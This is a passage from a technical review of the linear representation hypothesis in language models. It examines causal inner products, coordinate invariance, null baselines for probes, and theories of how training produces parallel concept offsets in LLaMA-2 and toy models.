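Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts. Most came from a standard set of analogies, such as verb→past tense and country→capital. Four were translations, and one paired common words with rarer synonyms. For each counterfactual word pair, the researchers estimated the concept direction from the concept's other pairs and projected the pair's offset onto it. They also projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words onto the concept direction. The counterfactual pairs aligned with the direction substantially better than random pairs for every concept except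 thing→part, as in bus→seats.

Leaving the tested pair out of the average mattered because $k$ mutually perpendicular offsets of equal length each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with their average. Pronoun→possessive had only four pairs, so if the tested pair had been included, four unrelated offsets would have shown an average alignment of 0.5.

Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. The exceptions were mostly among related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four translations. To test whether a direction can detect its concept in text, the researchers applied the French→Spanish direction, computed from output vectors alone, to Wikipedia passages. It separated French passages from Spanish ones, but the gender direction did not.

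The steering test used 15 prompts for which the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" and left the odds of "King" against "king" nearly unchanged. A moderate step made "queen" the most likely word after "Long live the", and the largest step made "woman" the most likely word after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

The ordinary inner product did surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, where it also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular. It failed most clearly on the word-frequency concept, which overlapped with many unrelated ones. In Gemma-2B it failed much more widely, while the causal inner product still grouped related concepts. Park and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2's training happened to spread its output vectors fairly evenly in all directions, in which case whitening changes little.

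Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tried to use the causal inner product to carry a concept direction from one language to another. Their method rotated one language's vectors onto the other's, and they expected whitening to improve the match. As a control, they whitened with a fake covariance matrix that had the real matrix's eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, so the control stretched the space by the same factors as real whitening but in random directions.

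Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and fake whitening in 51.0%. Neither version helped noticeably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the real directions for this purpose. It didn't test whether separable concepts are perpendicular.

Acharya and colleagues also found that concept directions from last-layer activations lie mostly where the output vectors vary little. On average, half of a direction's squared length fell in dimensions that hold only 7% of the output vectors' variance, compared with 24% for random directions. Differences between output vectors showed the opposite pattern. Whitening magnifies the low-variance dimensions, so it can greatly change the cosines between activation directions. Success with output vectors therefore doesn't justify using whitening in the middle layers.

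### Stating what a claim survives

Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, because we are free to change the coordinates of the activations. If a change of coordinates turns every activation $h$ into $Ah+t$, an offset $v$ between two activations becomes $Av$, because the shift $t$ cancels. A probe's weights $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep its outputs the same. An offset and a probe can therefore have a cosine of 0.9 in one set of coordinates and 0.2 in another.

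For the film reviews, the discriminant and the mean difference were 39 degrees apart, but whitening the activations by their within-group covariance makes the two directions identical. We can conclude little from the angle between a probe and a steering vector unless we have a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

Yao and colleagues ask researchers to specify the permitted changes of coordinates, the kind of object (offset, probe or subspace), the procedure that computes it, and the property they claim for it. The claim is stronger if the property holds under more changes of coordinates.

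| Change of coordinates | Properties it preserves |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Exact parallelism of offsets; the dimension of a subspace; whether two subspaces intersect |
| Rotation and uniform scaling, plus a shift | The above, and cosines between offsets, principal components and nearest neighbours |
| Rotation, plus a shift | The above, and lengths, distances and the size of a steering vector |

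The need for an inner product also depends on the method used to find the direction. Difference in means doesn't need one. PCA needs one to compare the variance in different directions, and a probe with a penalty on large weights needs one to measure the size of the weights.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model's weights are facts about the model people actually use. But they argue that an angle should be treated as a property of that one training run until someone shows that it is stable across several runs.

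Coordinates can also be changed inside the network. Each attention head weights earlier tokens using the inner products of query and key vectors. Multiplying all queries in the head by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves the head's computation unchanged (some position encodings allow fewer such matrices), but it can change the cosines between keys. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards earlier tokens according to those cosines, so it could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. The change doesn't affect the residual stream, where most work on concept directions takes place, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines there.

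### What equally good models must share

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) works out which linear properties two models must share if they give every token the same probability after every text. The simplest case is an older result for two models with the same number of dimensions. If one model's context vectors span the whole space, and the differences between its output vectors do too, then a matrix $A$ as above relates the two models exactly. Any property that all such matrices preserve holds in both models or in neither.

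Marconato and colleagues prove that, in the general case, equal predictions force a linear relation only between the parts of the vectors that affect the scores. For example, if a model has three dimensions and all differences between its output vectors lie in one plane, the part of a context vector perpendicular to that plane affects no probability. That part could differ in a second model in any way, even nonlinearly, and the predictions would still be the same.

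Their main theorem concerns appended questions. Let $x$ be a text and $q$ a question such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents $q$ linearly if the context vector after the question is a linear function of the one before it, plus a constant:

$$c(xq)=B_q\,c(x)+b_q .$$

This only has to hold in the subspace relevant to the possible answers. A linear probe on $c(x)$ can then predict how the model would answer the question before anyone asks it. If the subspaces involved lie within the parts that affect the scores, either all models with the same predictions represent $q$ linearly or none of them do.

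Parallelism has weaker protection. Marconato and colleagues show that two offsets are exactly parallel, within the part that affects the scores, only if the model's log-odds are proportional in every context:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\beta\,\log\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid x)}{P(\text{man}\mid x)} .$$

This rule doesn't hold in real text. In a report on a chess game, "queen" may be much more likely than "king" while "woman" and "man" are equally unlikely. Even a perfect model of English would therefore have offsets that are only roughly parallel, and how close to parallel they are depends on the inner product.

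The theorem has limited application to trained models because their predictions are never identical. It also doesn't explain why linear properties occur. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers find more parallelism than equal predictions require. Plots of the leading principal components often show parallel offsets, although large irrelevant distortions could hide them in an equally good model. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the training method or the architecture may favour some of the equivalent models over others. Jiang and colleagues try to identify such a bias with their latent-variable theory.

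### Hierarchies and nonsense categories

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without an opposite, such as "animal", by giving each one a vector with a length as well as a direction. The vectors for mammal, bird, fish and reptile then form the corners of a tetrahedron. Larger sets of categories form the equivalent shape in more dimensions, called a simplex.

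The theory also predicts right angles between levels of a hierarchy. The difference between the "animal" and "bird" vectors should be perpendicular to the "animal" vector, since learning that an animal is a bird doesn't make it any more of an animal. Park and colleagues tested the predictions in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and found that they held approximately. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that this approach treats a category as just a list of words and ignores the attributes that define it, such as having feathers.

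A more basic objection is that the same shapes appear without any hierarchy. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with categories of random, unrelated words, which also formed simplices. They then replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones, and the same geometry appeared after whitening. They conclude that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and make the same criticism of the perpendicular concepts in the earlier paper on LLaMA-2.

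The simplices are easy to explain because four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which four arbitrary points in thousands of dimensions almost never do.

Whitening can create right angles as well. Suppose the vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are four points in three dimensions that don't lie in one plane. Whitening turns the tetrahedron they form into a regular one. Gender, royalty and a nonsense concept that groups "man" with "queen" and "woman" with "king" are then all exactly perpendicular to one another. This happens even if the four original vectors are random. In the two-dimensional example, three directions can't all be perpendicular, and the nonsense concept has a causal cosine of 0.83 with gender, in absolute value. LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 tokens for 4,096 dimensions, so whitening doesn't force exact right angles there, but unrelated directions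 in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

The objection seems correct for right angles and simplices, which can't show that training has organised the concepts, but it doesn't affect the other results from LLaMA-2. With random output vectors, the offset from king to queen would not align with a direction estimated from other gender pairs, and the French→Spanish direction would not separate French passages from Spanish ones. The overlaps between related concepts, such as the translations, are also more informative than the many values near zero.

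Yao and colleagues defend the causal inner product on different grounds. Because Park and colleagues state their geometry explicitly, the two sides can argue about exactly which inner product supports the claim of perpendicularity. That clarifies the dispute but doesn't answer the result with random vectors. Answering it would require showing that real hierarchies fit the predicted geometry better than nonsense hierarchies of the same size, estimated in the same way.

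### What chance alone produces

The size of a chance cosine follows from a short argument. Take one random direction and any $d$ perpendicular axes. The squared cosines between the direction and the axes add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each averages $1/d$. The typical cosine between two random directions is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d},$$

or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

Real activations need a higher threshold because they vary far more along some directions than others. If the variances along the principal axes are $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, the average squared cosine between two random differences is roughly $\sum_i\lambda_i^2/(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2$, which equals $1/d$ only when all variances are equal. If 100 of the 4,096 dimensions hold all the variance in equal shares, the typical chance cosine is 0.1, about six times its value when all 4,096 variances are equal. A parallelism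 of 0.1 would then be no higher than chance. It is safer to measure the cosines between offsets of random word pairs from the same model, which is why the 100,000 random pairs were a good choice.

For probes, the simplest null comparison is to shuffle the labels and retrain. If a probe does no better on held-out texts with real labels than with shuffled ones, it has not detected the concept.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed a harder comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe for parts of speech could succeed by memorising a label for each word. Shuffling the labels doesn't test for this, because it also destroys any consistent link between a word and its label. Hewitt and Liang instead gave each word a random label and kept it fixed, so "cat" might always belong to class 7. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label.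 They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era. Small neural networks and linear probes identified parts of speech about equally well, but the neural networks also did well on the control task and so had low selectivity. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second but much less selective, so part of their advantage may have come from better access to the word's identity.

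Neither comparison shows whether training created the information. To test this, researchers run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Random layers preserve a lot of information about their input, so a probe can often recover word identity and anything that can be inferred from it. Only the improvement over the untrained copy is evidence of learning. The same control has also produced unfavorable results for sparse autoencoders.

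Interventions need null comparisons as well. To test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, researchers often choose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then swap the value of one variable between two inputs. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count this as support. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a test can match any network to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

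They also demonstrated this on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". With a flexible nonlinear map, language models with random weights passed the swap test 100% of the time, even though they couldn't do the task. These tests are therefore informative partly because the map has to be linear, and a researcher who relaxes that requirement has to show that the map isn't producing the result by itself.

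Even linear maps can be too flexible when there are few examples. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Simon Kornblith and colleagues on measures that treat two sets of activations as the same whenever an invertible linear map connects them. If there are at least as many dimensions as texts, such a measure generally can't distinguish between any two networks. For example, with 4,096-dimensional activations and 1,000 texts, a trained model would match an untrained one perfectly. To avoid this, researchers can use more texts than dimensions or a narrower class of maps, such as rotations.

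## A latent-variable model of next-token prediction and its test in LLaMA-2

A model's predictions don't fix the angles between its vectors, so something in the training must favour the parallel offsets that researchers find. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is at least partly due to gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in small steps that reduce the prediction error. They prove their claim for a toy model of language and then look for one of its consequences in LLaMA-2.

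### Texts that fix some concepts and leave others open

The toy model gives every combination of yes-or-no concepts its own token. If royalty and gender are the only concepts, the vocabulary is "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". A text fixes some concepts and leaves the others open, and the probabilities of the next token depend only on which concepts are fixed and how. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" and "On the throne sat a" both fix royalty and leave gender open, so the next-token probabilities are the same after either text.

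Each concept can be present, absent or open, so two concepts allow nine kinds of text. Seven concepts allow 2,187 kinds of text and 128 tokens. The concepts may depend on one another, and a graph shows which dependencies are direct.

This model has no layers. Each kind of text has its own context vector and each token its own output vector, and training can move all of them freely. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure does not depend on a particular architecture. But a theory without layers can only describe the last step of a real language model.

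### Equal odds give equal inner products

Their first result uses only the log-ratio formula. Suppose that gender is independent of royalty and that female words are half as likely as male ones whenever a text leaves gender open. Then for every such text $x$,

$$c(x)\cdot\big(u(\text{queen})-u(\text{king})\big)=\ln\tfrac12=-0.69,$$

and the same holds for $u(\text{woman})-u(\text{man})$. With two concepts, three kinds of text leave gender open. Give them these context vectors in four dimensions:

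- nothing fixed: (1, 0, 0, 0),
- royal: (1, 2, 0, 0),
- not royal: (1, −2, 0, 0).

If an offset's inner product with the first vector is −0.69, its first coordinate must be −0.69. To have the same inner product with the other two vectors, its second coordinate must be 0. So both gender offsets have the form (−0.69, 0, ?, ?). In general, if two offsets have equal inner products with each vector in a set of context vectors, they have the same projection onto the space those vectors span. The theorem is that the projections of all the concept's offsets onto this space are parallel.

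The theorem leaves the last two coordinates undetermined. For example, the king→queen offset could be (−0.69, 0, 5, 0) and the man→woman offset (−0.69, 0, 0, 5). If texts that fix gender as female have the context vector (0, 0, 2, 2) and texts that fix it as male have (0, 0, −2, −2), the model gives the right gender odds of about 22,000 to 1 in both pairs. It also gives the right odds where the text leaves gender open, even though the cosine between the two offsets is only 0.02.

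The theorem is vacuous for some concepts. For example, if female and male words are equally likely, their log-odds are zero, so the part of each offset that the theorem applies to has length zero.

The condition on the odds must also hold in texts that rule out both words, which makes it stronger than it looks. After a text about someone who is not royal, "king" and "queen" both have a true probability of zero, so their ratio is undefined and a model cannot learn it from any data. Jiang and colleagues say that the condition follows when the concepts are independent, but independence determines the ratio only where both words are possible. For "king" and "queen", those are texts that establish only that the person is royal, or that establish nothing about the person. For "man" and "woman", they are texts that establish only that the person is not royal, or again nothing. In this small example,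 the two pairs therefore share only the texts that establish nothing about the person.

When a concept depends directly on $k$ others, the offsets no longer have to be parallel, even within the restricted space. Jiang and colleagues prove, under a similar condition on the odds, that the offsets lie in a subspace of at most $2^k$ dimensions, so a concept with three direct neighbours could need up to eight dimensions.

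### How near-zero probabilities straighten the offsets

Their main result concerns the coordinates that the odds do not determine. When the preceding text fixes gender as female, "king" should have probability zero. A softmax probability can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores of "queen" and "king" apart.

Let $v=u(\text{queen})-u(\text{king})$. The part of the training error that comes from these impossible words behaves like

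$$L(v)=e^{-v\cdot c(\text{female})}+e^{\,v\cdot c(\text{male})}.$$

The first term is the probability of "king" divided by that of "queen" after a female text, and the second is the inverse ratio after a male text. This is the loss of a linear classifier with weights $v$ that separates female contexts from male ones. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of $c(\text{female})$ to $v$ and subtracts a multiple of $c(\text{male})$.

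The offset from "man" to "woman" has the same loss and the same two context vectors. Both offsets therefore grow in the same direction, and their different starting points matter less and less. For example, suppose the context vectors are fixed at (1, 0) for female and (−1, 0) for male, and the two offsets start in opposite directions, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training increases the first coordinate of each offset and doesn't change the second.

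| First coordinate of both offsets | Odds of the right gender | Cosine between the offsets | Training time, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.92 | 8 |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.98 | 1,150 |

Alignment increases quickly at first and then very slowly, because the error that drives it shrinks exponentially as the odds improve. The cosine reaches 1 only in the limit of infinite training.

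With less convenient context vectors, the offsets converge to the direction of the *maximum-margin classifier*, which leaves the widest gap between the two groups. In 2018, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved this for gradient descent with exponential loss. The classification problem is the same for every gender pair, so their offsets all converge to the same direction.

Real training also moves the context vectors, which have stayed fixed so far. Suppose the loss is $e^{-a\cdot v}$ for one context vector $a$ and one offset $v$. Each training step adds a small fraction of $v$ to $a$ and the same fraction of $a$ to $v$, so their sum grows without changing direction while their difference shrinks. If they start as the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), then when the sum has doubled in length and the difference has halved, they are (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25), and their cosine has risen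 from 0 to 0.88.

Jiang and colleagues combine the two arguments into one theorem. Under gradient descent, all offsets of a concept become parallel to each other and to the difference between the context vectors that fix the concept at each of its two values. They later test the second alignment, between context and output directions, in LLaMA-2.

The theorem requires the offsets and context vectors to start out mutually perpendicular, with equal lengths within each group. This assumption is mild because random vectors in many dimensions nearly satisfy it. A more serious restriction is that the theorem covers only part of the training. It includes only text that fixes gender as female or male and fixes nothing else, and it considers only the probabilities that are zero. Jiang and colleagues justify this by arguing that near-zero probabilities require the largest differences between vectors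 and so should mostly determine their directions.

Training on other texts can give offsets that point in different directions, as one of the paper's examples shows. Suppose the concepts are royalty, gender and language, and the model learns only from texts that fix both royalty and gender. The offset from "king" to "queen" is then parallel to the one from "roi" to "reine", but not to the one from "man" to "woman". The gender direction becomes the same for royal and ordinary people only when the model also learns from a wider range of texts.

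### Right angles between concepts

Another theorem explains why the directions of different concepts should be perpendicular. Suppose that "king" is three times as likely as "queen" after a text that fixes no concept. A text that fixes only royalty raises both probabilities by the same factor, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. By the log-ratio formula, the king→queen offset then has the same inner product with both context vectors, so it is perpendicular to their difference. If the context directions also match the output directions, as gradient descent encourages, the gender and royalty directions are perpendicular among the output vectors.

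Jiang and colleagues state this theorem for concepts that are unrelated in the graph, but the argument doesn't need that assumption. "King" and "queen" both already imply royalty, so confirming royalty can't change the odds between them, however strongly gender and royalty depend on each other. If each concept's offsets are parallel, the right angle follows whether or not the concepts are related. This fits the simulations, in which the directions of related concepts were also nearly perpendicular. So a right angle between two directions is no evidence that a model has learned that the concepts are independent.

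### The simulations

The theorems cover only part of the training process. To test whether their results hold for the whole process, Jiang and colleagues generated random sets of dependent concepts, drawing each conditional probability between 0.3 and 0.7. They then sampled complete lists of concepts, hid some entries at random and trained the vectors to predict the full list. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts, except in a separate test with fewer dimensions.

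The table gives average cosines between offsets of the same concept.

| Setting | Among output vectors | Among context vectors | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 5 concepts | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 7 concepts | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 7 concepts, trained with Adam | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 hiding patterns | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
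| 10 concepts, at most 100 hiding patterns | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| 10 concepts, some tokens missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some tokens missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

With every token and every kind of text available, the offsets became almost exactly parallel, and the cosines rose rapidly as the prediction error fell. Training with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter separately, gave only slightly lower cosines. This is reassuring because developers train most language models with Adam or a variant, while the theorems cover only plain gradient descent. Ten concepts allow 1,024 patterns of hidden entries, but 50 were enough for high cosines. Using fewer dimensions than concepts also lowered the alignment, but Jiang and colleagues don't consider the drop significant.

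The offsets aligned least well when tokens were missing. In this setting, Jiang and colleagues removed some combinations of concepts from the data, along with some kinds of text. With 12 concepts, the average cosine fell to 0.70 between context and output offsets, and to 0.55 between context offsets. They suggest that these larger simulations needed more training, or that the missing combinations created new zero probabilities that pull the vectors in other directions. This setting is also the most realistic, because LLaMA-2's vocabulary is large enough for every combination of only 14 yes-or-no concepts.

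The simulated data are also simpler than language because an impossible word has a probability of exactly zero, while the possible values of a concept left open by the context usually have moderate probabilities. This suits a theory in which zero probabilities determine the concept directions. In English, the odds of "queen" against "king" vary continuously from text to text and rarely reach either extreme.

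### Three tests in LLaMA-2-7B

For the first test, Jiang and colleagues reused the 27 word concepts from Park and colleagues. As in the simulations, output offsets of the same concept were noticeably aligned, and those of different concepts were nearly perpendicular. They take this to confirm that the toy model is a suitable stand-in for language models. But Park and colleagues had already reported the alignment, and the near-right angles could be due to chance.

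The other two tests are more original because they compare context vectors with output vectors. The theory predicts that translating a text from French to Spanish moves its context vector in roughly the direction from French words to Spanish words. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took translated sentences from OPUS Books, a collection of books in several languages. They drew 150 samples for each of four language pairs and kept texts of 20 to 150 tokens. They averaged the differences between the context vectors of each text and its translation, then compared the result with the average output offset of each of the 27 word concepts.

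For French–Spanish, the matching word concept had the highest cosine, followed by the other three translation concepts and then by verb forms. Judging by the chart scales in Jiang and colleagues' paper, the highest cosines were roughly 0.35 for French–Spanish, 0.3 for French–German, 0.2 for German–Spanish and 0.16 for English–French, compared with about 0.016 expected by chance. In all four cases, the matching concept and the related translation concepts scored much higher than unrelated concepts.

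These are absolute values, so a context direction pointing exactly the wrong way would have counted as a success. They are also cosines between averaged offsets, and averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each sentence or word, which can raise the cosine considerably. In the simulations, Jiang and colleagues instead computed the cosine for each pair of offsets and then averaged the results. The gap between 0.98 in the toy model and 0.35 in LLaMA-2 therefore probably understates the true difference.

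The test with Winograd schemas comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. These are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The table won't fit through the doorway because it is too wide" and the same sentence with "narrow". Jiang and colleagues compared the vector differences between such sentences with the vector differences between the words that distinguish them. The average cosine was 0.042 (maximum 0.161) when the words matched the sentences and 0.011 (maximum 0.081) when they didn't.

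Matching pairs had about four times the average cosine of non-matching pairs. But the matching pairs' average of 0.042 corresponds to an angle of 87.6 degrees, and the highest cosine among non-matching pairs was almost twice that average.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the Winograd sentences with the 27 word concepts and listed the three best matches. The pairs "wide"/"narrow" and "short"/"tall" matched the concept small→big, with cosines of 0.31 and 0.30. A pair about a daughter who is "a very charming woman" or "a very charming baby" matched male→female, also at 0.31. These cosines are far above chance, even for the best of many comparisons. But "woman" and "baby" differ mainly in age here, so this match is less convincing than the others.

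### What else predicts partial alignment

Jiang and colleagues attribute the low cosines to the complexity of natural language and to concepts that need more than one dimension. They take the partial alignment to "strongly validate our theoretical insights". This conclusion is too strong, because any model that predicts accurately would show much of the same pattern, regardless of how it was trained.

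Let $\Delta c$ be the change in the context vector from translating a French text into Spanish, and let $\Delta u$ be the offset from "année" to "año". By the log-ratio formula, $\Delta c\cdot\Delta u$ is the change in the log-odds of the Spanish word against the French one. Any competent model makes Spanish words more likely after Spanish text, so this inner product must be positive. Translation should hardly affect the odds of "actress" against "actor", so the inner product with a gender offset must be close to zero. Good prediction alone therefore makes the inner product larger for matching concepts than for non-matching ones.

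Dividing inner products by the vectors' lengths to get cosines can obscure this ordering, and accurate prediction does not determine those lengths. In the old coordinates, the context shift (0, 1) and the man→woman offset (0, 2) have a cosine of 1. In the new coordinates given by the matrix $A$ from the earlier example, they are (3, 1) and (0, 2), with a cosine of 0.32. Their inner product is 2 in both cases.

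Only the size of the cosines can therefore support a claim about gradient descent. A value of 0.35, more than twenty times the chance level, does suggest that training favours coordinates in which context and output directions roughly agree. But gradient descent isn't the only possible reason. Developers usually also train language models with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. The shortest two vectors with a given inner product are parallel, so a penalty on length favours alignment as well. (In a transformer the penalty applies to context vectors only indirectly, through the weights that produce them.)

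The theory of Park and colleagues predicts partial alignment without reference to the optimiser. Its context direction $\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}g$ always has a positive cosine with the output direction $g$. The cosine is close to 1 if the output vectors vary about equally in all directions and lower if they don't. Later work on training dynamics describes how unfinished training would also leave the alignment partial. Theories of word co-occurrence explain parallel offsets differently.

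Jiang and colleagues did not run the comparisons that could separate these explanations. One could train two copies of a model with different optimisers or different amounts of weight decay, and compare the cosines once both predict equally well. One could also measure the alignment at checkpoints during training, since their simulations show it rising rapidly as the error falls.

### Dropping the one-token-per-combination rule

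*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) removes the toy model's least realistic assumption. In its version, several combinations of concepts can produce the same token, a concept can have any number of values, and the causal links between concepts can form any pattern. It keeps the assumption that a text affects the next token only through its concepts.

Let $k$ be one complete combination of concepts. Bayes' rule then gives

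$$\log P(y\mid x)=\log P(k\mid x)+\log P(y\mid k)-\log P(k\mid x,y).$$

This holds for every $k$, so it also holds for an average over all combinations. Liu and colleagues weight each combination by $P(k\mid y)$, its probability given the token alone. The first term becomes a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the combinations given the text, and the second term depends only on the token. The third term is an error, which should be small when the text and token together almost determine the concepts.

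Subtracting the same equation for a reference token $y_0$ removes the softmax denominator and leaves $c(x)\cdot(u(y)-u(y_0))$ on the left. With one such equation per dimension, one can solve for the context vector:

$$c(x)\approx M\,\ell(x)+b.$$

Here $\ell(x)$ lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts given the text, and $M$ and $b$ are the same for all texts, so a context vector is approximately a linear function of these log-probabilities.

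The model implies that changing a yes-or-no concept shifts context vectors in parallel. Each row of $M$, measured against the reference token, comes from subtracting one set of probabilities from another, so its entries add up to zero and only differences between log-probabilities matter. If two texts differ in only one concept, and each text makes its concepts nearly certain, the context vector moves along one fixed direction by an amount proportional to the change in the concept's log-odds. Changing the odds from 99:1 to 1:99 moves it about twice as far as changing them from 9:1 to 1:9. For a concept with three values, such as a choice between three languages, the shifts span at most a plane.

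This result assumes perfect predictions but doesn't depend on how training achieved them. A change of coordinates changes only $M$, so the theory doesn't predict any particular cosine between context and output directions. It therefore supports the explanation based on accurate prediction rather than the one based on gradient descent.

Liu and colleagues replace the old assumption with a new one that is hard to judge. To keep the error small, they require that the tokens in the equations carry almost the same information about the concepts, and the smaller the error, the more similar that information must be. But $M$ is built from the differences in this information, so the condition also weakens the term that should carry the concepts. They acknowledge that the condition is difficult to verify rigorously in practice. Their theory, too, covers only the last layer.

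In simulations, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, as the theory predicts when a text determines its concepts more fully. Liu and colleagues also tested language models from the LLaMA-2 and Pythia families on the same 27 word concepts, with further tests on LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1. For each concept, they computed an offset and trained a linear probe, then scaled both to length 1. They took the dot product of every offset with every probe. The resulting 27-by-27 table was close to the identity matrix, with values near 1 for an offset and its own probe and smaller values elsewhere.

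Random vectors would produce much the same table. With one word pair per concept, the maximum-margin probe points exactly along the offset. With a few dozen pairs in thousands of dimensions, a probe still tends to lie close to their average offset, whether or not the pairs have anything in common. Unrelated directions would also be expected to give the small values elsewhere in the table. The pattern therefore supports the theory only as far as it exceeds a null baseline or holds for word pairs not used in training, and Liu and colleagues report such checks in an appendix. The theory also doesn't require a cosine near 1, since a good probe can point well away from the offset, as it did for the film reviews.

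Liu and colleagues also used the theory to evaluate sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder's direction represents a single concept, its strength should rise and fall with the probability that a supervised probe assigns to that concept. They trained four types of autoencoder on three Pythia models and searched for the best-matching direction for each concept. The average correlations were all below 0.8, where 1 would mean perfect recovery. This shows that the autoencoders don't fully recover the concepts that the probes detect, but because the evaluation assumes the theorem, it doesn't test it.

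### The level of transfer

In LLaMA-2, as in the toy model, context and output directions for the same concept are aligned above chance, most clearly for translation. The alignment is much weaker than in the toy model, where cosines are about 0.98. In LLaMA-2 they are at most about 0.35 for averaged translation offsets and 0.04 for single Winograd pairs.

Neither group varied a property of the training data in a language model, so whether any effect goes the predicted way is still untested. The simulations with missing tokens suggest a test: concepts whose words come in nearly complete sets, such as singular and plural nouns, should have better-aligned context and output directions than concepts with many gaps. The mechanism is also untested, because all the measurements come from trained models, and accurate prediction alone would produce the same ordering of matching and non-matching concepts.

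## Exactly solvable training dynamics and their test in open models

In the toy model of Jiang and colleagues, gradient descent makes a concept's offsets exactly parallel if training never stops. Bin Wang, Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi proved the same for the last layer of a network that has reached the lowest possible loss. In *How are linear representations learned?*, however, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) trained a small image network and measured the parallelism of the concept "shape" after every pass through the data. The parallelism didn't rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1.

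To explain such curves, they solved the whole course of training for a toy model called a *deep linear network*, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. It can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, as a single layer can, but its training is still nonlinear because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the others. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used these networks to study how a learner gradually extracts semantic structure from items and their properties. Earlier researchers had shown this mainly in simulations of more complex networks.

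### The shared part and the interaction

The toy data contain two yes-or-no concepts, shape (cube or sphere) and colour (red or blue), and therefore four classes. Let $s$ be 1 for cubes and −1 for spheres, and let $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The average vector of each class is then

$$\mu_{s,c}=m_0+s\,m_S+c\,m_C+sc\,m_{SC}.$$

The offset from sphere to cube is $2(m_S+m_{SC})$ for red objects and $2(m_S-m_{SC})$ for blue ones. Both offsets share $m_S$, while the *interaction* $m_{SC}$ changes sign with the colour. If the parts are perpendicular, as the theory assumes, parallelism depends only on the ratio of their squared lengths:

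$$\text{parallelism}=\frac{1-r}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{\lVert m_{SC}\rVert^2}{\lVert m_S\rVert^2}.$$

For example, $m_S=(2,0)$ and $m_{SC}=(0,1)$ give the offsets (4, 2) and (4, −2). The ratio is 0.25 and the parallelism 0.6. (Perpendicular parts also imply offsets of equal length, which real word pairs rarely have.)

The inputs have one such ratio, $r_x$, and the targets the network learns to predict have another, $r_y$. Separate labels for shape and colour have no interaction, so $r_y=0$. Next-word targets do have an interaction, as in the earlier example of "queen" in a chess report.

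For a network with one hidden layer, Yang, Saxe and Latham prove that the ratio in the hidden layer ends up at the geometric mean of the two:

$$\text{final parallelism}=\frac{1-\sqrt{r_x r_y}}{1+\sqrt{r_x r_y}}.$$

With $r_x=0.25$ and $r_y=0.16$, $\sqrt{r_x r_y}$ is 0.2 and the final parallelism is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. This is between the inputs' parallelism of 0.6 and the targets' 0.72. If either ratio is zero, the final parallelism is 1, which matches the older result for ordinary labels.

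### Why parallelism overshoots

The square root comes from the way each part grows. Let $g$ be the strength of one part in the hidden layer, meaning its squared length in suitable units. Under the theory's assumptions, $g$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{k\,g}{(1+g)^2},$$

where $k$ is the part's strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets. In the example, $k$ for the interaction is $0.25\times0.16=0.04$ times its value for shape.

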